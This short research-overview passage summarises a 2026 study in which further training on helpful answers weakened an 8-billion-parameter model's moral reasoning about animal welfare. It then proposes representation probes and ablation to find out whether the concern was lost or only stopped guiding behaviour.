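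A gap in concern can also develop during training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters that had first trained on texts about compassion for animals. Further training on helpful answers damaged its moral reasoning more than further training on code did. According to the paper, conventional training may leave models with a blind spot for animal welfare, and current safety tests would miss it because they focus on harm to humans. The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether the model lost its representation of animal suffering or kept it but stopped acting on it. Probes for animal suffering trained before and after the further training would help distinguish these possibilities, as would removing the representations they find.
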